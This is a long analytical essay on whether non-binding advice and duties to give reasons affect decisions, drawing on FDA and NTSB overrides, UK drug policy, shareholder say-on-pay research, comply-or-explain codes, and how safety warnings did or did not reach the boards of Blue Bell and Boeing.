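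In 2025, the FDA overrode three of the seven votes that advisory committees held on drugs. Two of the three were approvals after a negative vote. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* takes this count from Jefferies, an investment bank, which put the rate for 2020 to 2024 at 16%. An agency that still overrode 16% of votes would reach three or more out of seven by chance about one year in eleven, so the rise to 43% is much weaker evidence of a change than the fall in the number of meetings.

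Prasad then left at the end of April 2026, and the commissioner, Marty Makary, left two weeks later. Their successors said they wanted more committee meetings. In June the vaccine committee voted 9–0 for Moderna's new flu vaccine for people aged 50 to 64 (BioSpace's *Moderna’s mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm*). The FDA had briefly refused to review the vaccine four months earlier. At the end of July another committee voted 10–3 for a skin cancer treatment from Replimune and 9–3 against a heart treatment from Capricor for boys with muscular dystrophy (BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*). The agency followed all three votes, approving the vaccine and the cancer treatment in August and rejecting Capricor's treatment (BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*).

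The Replimune case suggests that a committee can still change an outcome. The FDA had rejected the treatment twice without a committee vote, and its own reviewers told the committee that the company's trial was "not interpretable". The agency approved the treatment after the committee voted. The FDA's new leaders might have approved it anyway, since they had already reversed several of their predecessors' decisions.

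### Advice that requires an answer

Some American safety bodies, unlike the FDA's committees, are entitled to a reply from the agency they advise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and recommends changes. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department accepts and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes each recommendation and reply in a free public database.

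The law also covers delay, which most duties to respond do not. Every year the Secretary must report to Congress on recommendations about airlines, listing the refusals and explaining any missed deadline.

The NTSB also judges the response, and can close a recommendation with the label "unacceptable action". InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed the 1,396 recommendations that the board had made since 2000 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Nearly 25% had either received that label or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. So an agency that must reply can still refuse many recommendations. The rate is slightly higher than the FDA's, but the board often asks for costly new rules, while an FDA committee usually votes on a product that a company already wants to sell.

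In one of the best-known refusals, the FAA declined in 2005 to require child seats for children under two, who may fly on a parent's lap. The NTSB had wanted the requirement, but the FAA estimated that some parents would drive rather than buy an extra ticket, and that more children would die on the roads as a result. Whether or not the estimate was right, others can check it, and a duty to respond is meant to bring out reasons of that kind.

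The board's own figures are little help in judging whether the duty makes agencies more willing to comply. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the acceptance rate between 80.5% and 82.5% in every year from 1988 to 2008. A rate that steady is probably cumulative, covering all past recommendations, so it would barely move even if agencies suddenly changed their behaviour. Congress rewrote the yearly reporting rule in 2003, and the rate went from 81.9% that year to 82.3% in 2005.

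An agency can also accept advice quickly and carry it out slowly. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March. The Transportation Secretary acted on them at once, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB's final report, in early 2026, made 50 recommendations. Six months later, the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the safety gaps behind the crash, and urged Congress to finish a bill on them.

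The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises on safety at American nuclear weapons sites, and the Energy Secretary must publish a decision to accept or reject each of its recommendations. If the Secretary rejects one, the board can reaffirm it. The Secretary must then decide again, publish the reasons and send them to Congress. Rejecting a recommendation therefore takes more work than accepting it, which may discourage rejections over small matters.

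A duty to explain can have more force than either of these procedures when courts enforce it. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews national limits on air pollution for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain any important difference between a limit it proposes and the committee's advice. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained how that limit protected public health, and sent the limit back for reconsideration. The EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012. The ruling was not the only reason, since a new president had taken office in the meantime, but the old limit would have been easier to keep if the EPA had never had to justify it.

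### Britain's drugs council

British ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's legal class, which determines the penalties for having or selling it. They don't have to follow the advice. Against the council's advice, the government moved cannabis up to class B in January 2009 and refused to move ecstasy down from class A in February.

That October the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed the council's chair, David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain. Nutt had argued in a published lecture that alcohol and tobacco do more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Johnson believed that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several other members resigned in protest.

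The dispute was about whether an adviser could keep disagreeing in public after ministers rejected the advice, not about ministers' right to reject it. In 2010 the government responded with principles for scientific advice, which say that advisers keep their academic freedom and that ministers should publicly explain decisions to go against advice. Ministers therefore have something close to a duty to give reasons when they reject the council's advice.

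Ministers overruled the council again in 2014, when they banned khat, a stimulant leaf. In March 2023 the council advised against making nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, a controlled drug, because the penalties would be out of proportion to the harm. Within weeks the government said it would do so anyway, largely because of antisocial behaviour, and possession became a crime that November.

Everyone who followed the subject knew about the override, but it seems to have done ministers very little harm. In the override model's terms, p was close to 1 but c was small. Voters tired of gas canisters in their local park may even have preferred a government that ignored its scientists. Two cases can't show whether ministers would have overridden the council more often without the principles of 2010. To find out, someone would have to go through the council's advice since 1971 and compare how often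 ministers overrode it before and after 2010.

### Replacing the vaccine committee

In June 2025 the US Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which has advised on national vaccine policy since 1964. He called them a "rubber stamp" for industry. Replacing them took about two days, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* in the public health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist.

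In December the new committee weakened the recommendation on hepatitis B vaccination. The government would probably have had to publicly overrule the old committee to get that result, but with new members it only had to take their advice. This kind of change doesn't show up in the override rate, or in reports that cover only departures from advice. Making the committee's advice binding would have made matters worse, since the new members' votes would have bound everyone else.

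On 5 January 2026 the Health Department bypassed even the new committee, issuing a heavily revised childhood vaccine schedule without a vote. When doctors' organisations sued, the government argued that the committee was "purely advisory" and that Kennedy could change the schedule without it (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*).

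On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, temporarily blocked the changes. He suspended 13 appointments, every vote the new members had taken and the January schedule, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). By his count, at most six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines, so the committee probably failed the legal requirement of balance. He also found that the department could not simply bypass the committee, because several laws on insurance and public health programmes refer to its recommendations and so give them legal effects that ordinary advice doesn't have. He found too that the department had given no adequate reason for abandoning its usual procedure.

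The judge relied on rules about who may sit on the committee, when the government must consult it and how an agency must justify a change, not on a rule against overriding advice. But the ruling left the committee unable to meet, and one member told Owermohle and colleagues that some pressing matters might need a vote. The government appealed in May, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026).

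The FDA's committees are open to similar pressure. GAO auditors note that the Health Secretary or the FDA commissioner can remove their members and appoint new ones. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* reports that the committee due to vote on the Replimune and Capricor treatments had only four standing members shortly before it met, and that the agency had until two days before the meetings to name the others. If an agency can choose most of a committee once it knows which product is under review, it can influence the vote through its appointments. In September the FDA (2026) began a national search to fill committee vacancies for terms of up to four years. It would be harder to choose members with a particular product in mind that far ahead.

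## Do company boards act on votes and codes that do not bind them?

Shareholders sometimes advise company directors by voting, and the directors can't dismiss them the way a health secretary can dismiss a committee that gives unwelcome advice. In the United States, most shareholder proposals are recommendations that the board may ignore even if a majority supports them. In Britain, a national code describes how companies should organise their boards, and a company that departs from it has to explain why.

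Hundreds of companies hold the same kind of shareholder vote every year, and some countries have made votes on pay binding while others have kept them advisory. Researchers can therefore compare how different rules affect broadly similar boards, which is much harder to do with ministers or drug regulators. However, shareholders aren't an expert committee, and the votes researchers have studied concern pay and control of the company, not safety.

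### How often boards did what a majority asked

*Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) covers 2,546 corporate governance proposals at large American companies from 1997 to 2004. Of these, 620 won a majority of votes. Boards carried out 193 of those (31%) at least in part within a year, an override rate of 69%.

That is about three times the highest overall rate for the FDA, but the two rates aren't comparable because boards had already opposed, in writing, nearly all the proposals that reached a vote. A board that likes a proposal can adopt it before the meeting, and the shareholder then withdraws it.

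The rate also depends on how one counts repeated proposals. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, the same proposal won a majority six years in a row, and the board ignored it each time. If each proposal is counted only once per company, boards eventually carried out half of them.

Boards gave way much more readily on some subjects than on others:

| What the majority asked for | Share that boards carried out within a year |
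| --- | --- |
| Confidential voting by shareholders | 69% |
| A shareholder vote on large severance deals for executives | 67% |
| Removal of a "poison pill", a device that makes a hostile takeover very expensive | 40% |
| An end to rules that require more than a simple majority | 37% |
| Election of all directors every year, instead of in batches | 22% |

Boards resisted most when shareholders wanted the power to replace all the directors at once.

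Boards acted more often on proposals that won larger majorities. They carried out 24% of those that won between 50% and 60% of the vote, and more than 39% of those that won between 70% and 90%. Directors may have felt more pressure from a bigger vote, or they may have taken it as better evidence that the proposal was sound. Formal approval made little difference. Among proposals with 50% to 60% support, boards carried out 22% of those that fell short of the threshold for official approval, compared with 24% of those that met it.

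Boards carried out 5 of 31 majority-backed proposals (16%) in 1997 and 66 of 156 (42%) in 2003. Between those years, the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, and several other companies followed. Directors who ignored a majority vote then risked public campaigns against their re-election, and Institutional Shareholder Services, a proxy adviser (a firm that tells investors how to vote), recommended withholding votes from them.

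In both years, the votes were advisory and companies sent shareholders the board's reasons for opposing a proposal along with the proposal. A duty to give reasons therefore can't explain why compliance more than doubled. Pressure on directors is a likelier cause, although new laws and stock exchange rules were also pushing companies towards reform.

### When an advisory vote tells the board nothing

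A board might ignore an advisory vote because it doubts that the result reflects what shareholders know. Levit and Malenko (2010), in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, describe a model in which that doubt is justified when the interests of managers and shareholders are far apart. An advisory vote then conveys nothing about shareholders' views, although a binding vote always conveys some information.

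For example, nine shareholders with equal stakes vote on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad for them. Each has a private opinion that is right two times in three. The shareholders want the proposal if it is more likely to be good than bad, but the board dislikes it and will give way only if it is at least 90% sure that the proposal is good. If everyone votes honestly, the board needs seven votes in favour to be that sure.

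One shareholder's vote then matters only if exactly six of the other eight vote in favour. A shareholder who privately thinks the proposal is bad should reason that there would then be six opinions for it and three against, making it 89% likely to be good, and so vote in favour. All nine reason this way and vote yes whatever they privately think, so the board learns nothing from the unanimous result.

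If a simple majority bound the board, one shareholder's vote would matter only when the other eight split four to four. That shareholder's private opinion would then tip the balance, so each shareholder would vote honestly.

An activist investor who threatens to replace the directors can make the advisory vote informative again, but only if the activist's interests differ substantially from those of the other shareholders. The cost of a campaign may be part of the reason. An activist who shares the other shareholders' aims but pays for the campaign alone would also wait for overwhelming support, again giving shareholders a reason to exaggerate, whereas one who wants the proposal more than they do might act on a bare majority.

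Shareholders vote unanimously in the model's extreme result, but not at ordinary meetings. The governance proposals that Ertimur and colleagues studied won 31% of the vote on average. The incentive to exaggerate could still matter in a safety committee whose members vote without first sharing what they know. If they expect the chief executive to act only on a near-unanimous warning, members with mild safety concerns have a reason to vote for it.

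### Just above and just below half

Boards rarely adopt proposals that lose. Ertimur and colleagues checked 126 proposals that received between 30% and 50% of the vote and found that boards had carried out four (3%), compared with 24% of proposals that narrowly won a majority. But winning proposals may simply be better than losing ones, which could explain the difference.

Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe (2015), in *Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance*, avoided this problem by comparing narrow wins with narrow losses. They used 250 proposals from 2006 to 2010 that asked American companies to hold a regular advisory vote on executive pay ("say on pay"). Managers recommended voting against over 99% of them, and only 51 passed. In 88 cases, the result was within five percentage points of 50%. Whether such a proposal gets 49.9% or 50.1% is close to chance, so companies just above and just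 below 50% should otherwise be alike.

A narrow win made it 40 to 50 percentage points more likely that the company would introduce the pay vote. The estimate is imprecise because so few proposals passed, but it is some of the best evidence that purely advisory votes change decisions. New information can't explain a jump of that size, because a board learns almost nothing about its shareholders from 50.1% support that it wouldn't have learnt from 49.9%. Directors must expect consequences for defying a majority that they don't expect for defying a large minority.

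Share prices rose by 1.8% to 2.7% on the day a say-on-pay proposal narrowly passed, compared with when one narrowly failed. Allowing for the chance that the board would ignore the vote, Cuñat and colleagues estimate that adopting say on pay made a company worth about 5% more. Profitability improved over the following year, but they found no consistent change in the amount or form of chief executives' pay. They suggest that the pay vote works as a regular vote of confidence in the chief executive.

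### What advisory pay votes changed

At the end of 2002, Britain became the first country to require companies to hold an advisory shareholder vote on executive pay. In *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation*, Ferri and Maber (2009) found no change in the level or growth of chief executives' pay afterwards, but pay became more sensitive to poor performance. The effect was stronger at companies where many shareholders had voted against the pay report. It also appeared at companies with unusually high pay, regardless of how shareholders voted, which suggests that some boards acted before shareholders objected.

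Ferri and Maber (2013), in the *Review of Finance*, report that some boards responded to a bad vote by removing terms that critics called rewards for failure, such as generous severance contracts. Conyon and Sadler (2010), in *Shareholder Voting and Directors' Remuneration Report Legislation*, found little evidence that pay was lower at companies that had earlier faced heavy dissent.

British boards thus seem to have given up terms that were hard to defend while keeping the amounts paid. According to VoxEU, the governance code also required a company that went against a pay resolution to tell shareholders why.

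An American model produces a larger estimate of the effect on pay amounts. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Impact Does Say-on-Pay Have on Executive Compensation?* (2024), John Barry of Rice University estimates that the advisory vote lowers chief executives' total pay by about 6.6% and raises company value by 2.4%. Pay packages receive 93% support from shareholders on average, and only 7% of votes count as failures, which in practice means support below 70%. Barry argues that the low failure rate hides the effect, because boards set pay months earlier with a possible failure in mind.

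Barry used data on pay and votes to estimate what boards and shareholders care about, then calculated what pay would have been without a vote. He did not observe the same companies with and without a vote, so the 6.6% depends on how accurate his model is. But British researchers could easily have missed an effect of that size, because pay varies so much between companies and from year to year.

### Do binding votes do more?

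Barry also used the model to test a binding vote, which raised pay and lowered company value. In this scenario, a chief executive whose package is voted down gets the same pay as the year before. Shareholders then hesitate to vote no because they might lock the company into an outdated package, so boards have less to fear from the vote.

The result depends heavily on what happens after a failed vote. If a failed vote cut the chief executive's pay by a fifth instead of leaving it unchanged, shareholders might be more willing to use their power. A safety veto has a similar weakness if the fallback is unattractive. If blocking a new design leaves the battery company's old, slightly more dangerous battery on sale, the committee will approve some new designs that it would like to send back.

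Switzerland has tried binding shareholder votes on the actual amounts executives are paid. In March 2013, 68% of voters backed a constitutional amendment, the "Fat-Cat Initiative". Under the original plan, shareholders would vote on cash bonuses after the year in which executives earned them. If shareholders refused, the company couldn't pay the bonuses and had to reclaim any it had already paid. The government's final rules, issued that November, also let companies hold the vote in advance, on a total budget for bonuses.

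Wagner and Wenk (2024), in *Binding Say-on-Pay and Shareholder Value*, measured how the share prices of 81 to 84 large Swiss companies moved around four announcements leading up to these rules. When the strict plan advanced, investors favoured companies that paid their chief executives unusually large bonuses and share awards. Shares in a company one standard deviation above the norm for such pay did 0.84 percentage points better over three days. Shares in companies that paid bonuses only in cash did 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than others.

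Investors probably expected the vote to curb excessive pay but worried that executives would have less reason to work if they could lose a bonus afterward. Most of these differences shrank or disappeared when the government allowed votes in advance. The share prices reflect only what investors expected, in a small sample over a few days, but Wagner and Wenk cite a laboratory experiment with consistent results, in which binding pay votes, but not advisory ones, distorted investment decisions.

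About two-thirds of Swiss companies chose to vote on all executive pay in advance. Companies whose chief executives had received abnormally high variable pay cut that pay by around 30%, especially if they chose to vote afterwards. That is a much bigger change than any found after Britain's advisory vote. Part of the cut may have happened anyway, since pay that is abnormally high in one year tends to fall back. Companies also chose their own voting system, so those that chose the stricter one may already have intended to cut pay.

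Shareholders have seldom used the Swiss veto. Wagner and Wenk count three rejected pay packages. Two were for the directors of Sika, a chemicals company whose majority shareholder was in dispute with the board, and one was for the executives of GAM, an asset manager. A count of vetoes leaves out Credit Suisse, where executives gave up 40% of their bonuses shortly before the 2017 annual meeting, after large proxy advisers and some investors had said they would oppose the packages.

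In 2013, Britain gave shareholders a binding vote on a company's pay policy at least every three years and kept their yearly advisory vote on what it paid. *Is say on pay working?* examined companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, from 2009 to 2017. Those that faced heavy dissent changed their pay practices in the following years, and pay became more closely tied to performance. But Ferri and Maber had already found a similar strengthening of the link between pay and performance under the advisory vote. The binding rule also applied to all these companies from about the same time, so there was no similar group without it for comparison.

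According to an earlier draft by Wagner and Wenk (2021), *Agency versus Hold-up*, Correa and Lel (2016) compared countries and found that pay votes with a binding element did less to align pay with performance than purely advisory ones. This is weak support for advisory votes, because the binding group included very different rules. For example, Denmark's votes covered future pay policy, while South Africa's covered only the pay of non-executive directors.

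### Comply or explain

In 1992 a committee under the businessman Sir Adrian Cadbury drew up a code of good practice for the boards of British listed companies. Companies didn't have to follow it, but they had to say whether they did and explain any departure, an arrangement that became known as comply or explain. The code has since grown into the UK Corporate Governance Code, and many other countries have copied it, as FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) notes. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) is the regulator that maintains the Code.

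Companies explain their departures from the Code in their annual reports, so shareholders should learn of every departure that a company admits to. But Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied British companies that departed from the Code and found that many gave explanations with little content, or none at all. For example, a company whose chair is also its chief executive can formally satisfy the rule by writing that the arrangement "suits the company's present needs". A useful explanation would also include who checks the chair's decisions and when the arrangement will end.

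Explanations have since improved, according to the regulator. FRC (2025) reviewed 100 listed companies and found that those departing from the Code increasingly gave clear and specific reasons. A year earlier, FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) had found that fewer companies were departing from the Code, mainly because more had moved away from old contracts and brought executives' pension contributions into line with it. This looks like a real change in behaviour, since shareholders can check contribution rates.

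The average quality of explanations can rise without any company improving its own. If ten companies depart from the Code and the four with the weakest explanations start to comply, the average will rise even if the other six don't change a word.

Companies that report no departures from the code may be the greater problem. In March 2026, FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard departures with suspicion. Companies therefore declare full compliance even when another arrangement would serve their shareholders better, and write boilerplate that reveals little about how they are run.

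This resembles the case in the override model where the audience can't tell good reasons from bad ones. An investor with shares in 500 companies may find it easier to vote against every departure than to read the explanations. Complying is then safer than explaining for a small company with an unusual but sensible board. The Code can therefore strongly influence boards without binding them, though not always for the better.

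### The 20% rule and the register that tracked it

The Code has a separate duty to explain that covers shareholder votes. If at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation, the company should say how it will consult shareholders and later report what it did. This applies even though the board has won the vote, often by a wide margin.

From 2017, the Investment Association, which represents British fund managers, kept a public register at the government's request of companies where shareholder dissent had passed 20%. Its *Over one fifth of FTSE companies listed on public register* reports that 22% of the more than 640 companies with meetings in 2017 appeared on the register, some because they had withdrawn a resolution. Only 31% of the companies on the register had publicly explained how they were addressing shareholders' concerns.

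The association could also see which companies repeatedly faced the same complaint. Sheen's *IA warns 32 FTSE All-Share 'worst offenders' of shareholder revolts* reports that it wrote to 32 "worst offenders" that it thought had not responded properly to dissent on the same issue over two years. Being on a public list had not been enough to get a proper response from at least those companies.

In October 2025 the government had the register closed, arguing that it duplicated the Code. The Investment Association's *Comment on the discontinuation of the Public Register* (2025) says the register had achieved its purpose. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that a group led by the head of the London Stock Exchange had lobbied for the closure. The group also wanted to end the duty to report on consultation, and called the 20% threshold "arbitrary and distorting". Makortoff's *Register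 of boardroom excess shut down amid drive to cut red tape* (2025) reports that a think tank objected that companies could now bury pay controversies.

The complaint about the threshold has some merit. Equiniti's *The Public Register Is Gone; Shareholder Dissent Remains* (2026) counted about 3,800 resolutions between January and May 2026, of which 52 won less than 80% support. Fourteen of the 52 sought authority over share capital, such as issuing new shares. The two main proxy advisers had backed the board on all fourteen, and Equiniti, which advises companies on such votes, attributes the dissent mainly to who owned the shares.

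The votes are still public, and Equiniti's count shows that a firm with the staff can find them, but an ordinary investor has to look through companies' announcements one at a time. Closing the register did not change the duty to explain, but it probably reduced the number of people who notice whether a company has met it.

### Are directors afraid for their seats?

Directors may act on non-binding votes because shareholders can remove them. If so, published explanations would add little. Some of the evidence from Ertimur and colleagues supports this. They followed outside directors (those who aren't employees) at companies where a proposal had won a majority. About 15% were no longer on the board a year later. Directors were 2.8 percentage points, or about a fifth, less likely to have left if the board had carried out a majority-backed proposal. They were a third less likely to have left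 when those proposals had averaged more than 70% support. Directors who complied were also about a fifth less likely to lose seats at other companies.

These are correlations. Boards that listen to shareholders may keep their directors for other reasons, although the result held after the researchers allowed for age, company performance, accounting scandals and lawsuits.

After allowing for a proposal's own support, boards were no more likely to carry it out when at least one director had just lost 20% or more of the vote. This suggests that fear for their seats was not the main motive, although support for proposals and votes against directors tend to go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A protest vote also didn't clearly predict that a director would leave unless it came with a public campaign, and only 46 of the 620 majority votes coincided with such a campaign.

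An extra risk of about 3 in 100 is also too small to explain everything that boards do. A director might accept confidential voting to avoid that risk, since it requires giving up little, but probably would not accept yearly elections, which put the director's seat at risk every year. Boards did resist yearly elections most. They were more likely to carry out a proposal if another company in their industry had recently adopted a similar one, so directors apparently also care about looking different from their peers, or learn from what others do.

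Shareholder opposition in Britain has increasingly targeted individual directors. Thirteen of the 52 contested resolutions in Equiniti's count were elections of directors, and the chairs of pay committees were among the most common targets. A director who wins with 75% of the vote keeps the seat, but the votes against are a public warning.

None of these studies measures the effect of an explanation by itself. Researchers could use the 20% rule to do this by comparing companies where 20.1% of votes went against the board with companies where 19.9% did, as Cuñat and colleagues did around 50%. Shareholders would be about equally unhappy at both, but only the companies above 20% have to explain themselves. If those companies made more changes afterwards, the duty to explain would be the likely reason. While the register existed, they also appeared on a public list, so the comparison would have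 mixed the effects of explaining and being named. Votes since October 2025 avoid that problem, but with only 52 contested resolutions in five months, it could take many years to collect enough close cases.

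## How does a company's board learn that safety warnings were set aside?

Directors can overrule a chief executive who rejects safety advice, but only if someone tells them about it. Shareholder votes and governance codes may make directors more willing to listen, but neither is a way to send a warning from the factory floor to the board. Suppose warnings at the battery company have to go through four managers, and each manager passes on 80% of them. About 41% of the warnings (0.8⁴) then reach the directors. If each manager passes on half, about 6% do.

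### What Delaware law asks of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. In 1996, a Delaware court ruling on a case about the health-care company Caremark described a duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to stay informed about serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the state's chief justice, Strine (2019), set out two ways to breach this duty. Directors may completely fail to set up any system of reporting or control, or they may set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't learn of problems.

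Directors do not breach their duty merely because the company's reporting system works badly. In one case, a bank paid $50 million in fines after its employees broke an anti-crime law, but the courts dismissed the claim against its directors, who had put considerable resources into compliance. A court also dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors over failures that had killed customers. The company had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the shareholders could argue only that the system should have been better.

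The duty is therefore much weaker than a duty to report overrides. Directors must try to get information about the main risks, but no rule requires that they hear of each warning a manager rejects.

Shareholders enforce the duty by suing on the company's behalf. They must first give specific reasons why the board can't be trusted to decide whether the company should sue, and they usually find those reasons by demanding internal records. The Blue Bell and Boeing decisions both came at this early stage, when a judge must accept well-supported allegations as true. The accounts below are therefore the shareholders' version of events, drawn largely from the companies' documents.

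### Fifteen positive tests at Blue Bell

Blue Bell, a Texas company, makes almost nothing but ice cream. From 2009, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found problems at its plants, such as condensation dripping into cartons, and reported some of these directly to the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Tests then found listeria, a bacterium that can kill, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

Management received the results but, according to the complaint, did not pass them on. Kruse also chaired the board from 2014, so the person best placed to inform the other directors was one of the managers they were supposed to oversee. The minutes for 2014 mention sanitation once, in September, when the head of operations told the board that an outside audit had gone well.

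On 13 February 2015, Texas health officials told Blue Bell that they too had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later but didn't discuss the finding. The directors first heard of the problem on 25 February, two days after the company had begun a limited recall. By late April it had recalled all its products. Eight people had fallen ill, and three of them died.

A lower court dismissed the case. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside testing and regular management reports on operations, so the judge thought the shareholders were really complaining about how well the system worked. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. Strine explained that following food regulations showed only that managers had met routine requirements. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers at any company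 mention operations at board meetings, so such reports couldn't satisfy the board's duty.

It's less clear that the directors would have acted if they had known. When they did learn of the outbreak, they left the response to management, and a month later they passed a resolution supporting Kruse and his team. In February 2016 they voted to split his two jobs, then reversed the vote after he threatened to resign as chief executive. Under a reporting duty, these directors would have learned about the listeria, but they wouldn't have been any more willing to overrule Kruse.

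### Where the warnings stopped at Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It did so on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. The court's opinion in the shareholders' lawsuit, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), describes several earlier warnings and how far each one got.

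In 2013 engineers proposed a feature that could detect a false sensor reading. Managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle told the head of the 737 programme that he had seen military operations shut down over far smaller safety problems. The programme head replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization", and the senior manager retired soon afterwards.

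Boeing had a Safety Review Board for such concerns, but it had no link to the company's directors. Mid-level managers, such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer, handled the concerns it received. None of the directors' five committees was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. Some staff complaints reached senior management, but according to the lawsuit, none reached the board of directors.

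After the first crash, the aviation regulator, the FAA, estimated that without a software fix the fleet would have a fatal accident every two to three years on average. Boeing's own analysis matched this estimate. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, nevertheless told the directors that the aircraft was safe. He held an optional conference call with them on 23 November. His notes for the call mention MCAS and a planned improvement to it, but nobody took minutes, so the record doesn't show what the directors heard or asked.

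The directors had no information before the first crash, but after it they had a public warning. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, and one director sent Muilenburg, the chief executive, a news summary that included the article. Muilenburg told the board that the report was false, and the directors relied on his account. In February 2019 the board decided to delay any investigation, and 13 days later the second aircraft crashed.

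Zurn let the shareholders pursue their claims that the directors had set up no reporting system for safety and had ignored the first crash. She dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the shareholders hadn't shown that the board was unable to sue the officers itself. The lawsuit therefore put more pressure on directors who had never heard the early warnings than on the managers who had received them.

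The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. They denied wrongdoing and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*, cited the expense and uncertainty of a lawsuit. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* reports that insurers would pay the money to Boeing, minus the lawyers' fees. In 2020, Boeing had put the cost of the crisis at $22.5 billion or more, so the settlement was about 1% of that amount. Since insurers paid, the case probably harmed the directors' reputations more than their finances.

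### A direct line to the directors

Boeing began changing its reporting lines long before the settlement. In April 2019 the board set up a temporary committee to review how the company designed and built aircraft. Only one director attended more than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions. The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August on the temporary committee's advice.

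Boeing also moved all its engineers into a single reporting line under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. A new product safety organisation reported both to the chief engineer and to the directors' safety committee. In 2021 the company appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer.

The settlement required some of this. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the shareholders' lawyers, lists mandatory reports to the safety committee from the chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer. At least three directors must have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing also agreed to keep an ombudsperson for five years to hear safety concerns from staff.

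The mandatory reports are probably the most useful part. Muilenburg chose what to tell the directors and when, but the safety officer now has to report to them whether or not the chief executive wants it. The ombudsperson reports to the safety officer, so that channel still depends on the safety officer passing concerns on.

In 2019, Muilenburg began receiving weekly reports on safety issues that ordinary engineers had discussed. He eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. This is some evidence that the missing reports mattered, although he had the benefit of hindsight and a reason to blame the reporting system.

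### Did staff concerns reach the top?

Congress ordered an outside review of safety management at Boeing after the crashes. The review panel's 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, universities and other manufacturers. They interviewed more than 250 people and published their findings in 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

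The panel found that many concerns could get lost before they entered the new system. Boeing opened an online portal, Speak Up, in 2019, but employees doubted that it kept them anonymous and preferred to tell their manager. Managers didn't consistently enter what they heard into the company's safety system, and the panel couldn't confirm that anyone tracked and resolved those concerns. A warning that an engineer mentions to a supervisor may therefore not reach the directors, even if they have a direct line to the safety officer.

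Some managers could also end up investigating reports from their own chain of command while deciding the pay and promotion of whoever made them. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report. Boeing had moved the engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf under separate management, which reduced opportunities for retaliation, but some still worked for their old supervisors in practice.

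Pilots similarly complained that their views didn't consistently reach the meetings where executives made the most important decisions, and that whether anyone heard them depended on who held the senior posts. Interviewees at the FAA also described cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the approving engineers and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either.

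The board had tied executives' bonuses to product safety, but the measure made up only about 4% of the annual award for 2022.

These findings come mostly from interviews, so they show where concerns could be held up but not how many were. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its efforts to protect the approving engineers had worked, but the company didn't provide any. A random audit, like the one that would check a company's reports of overrides, could measure what share of the concerns raised with managers reached the directors.

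Since then, the US transport department's inspector general has begun to examine how the FAA supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers (airliners.de, *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*). In November 2026 Boeing's safety chief said the company needed to stay close to factory workers to keep difficult safety information flowing as it built more aircraft (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). The aim is sensible, but it doesn't show that the information now reaches the directors.

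### What gets written down

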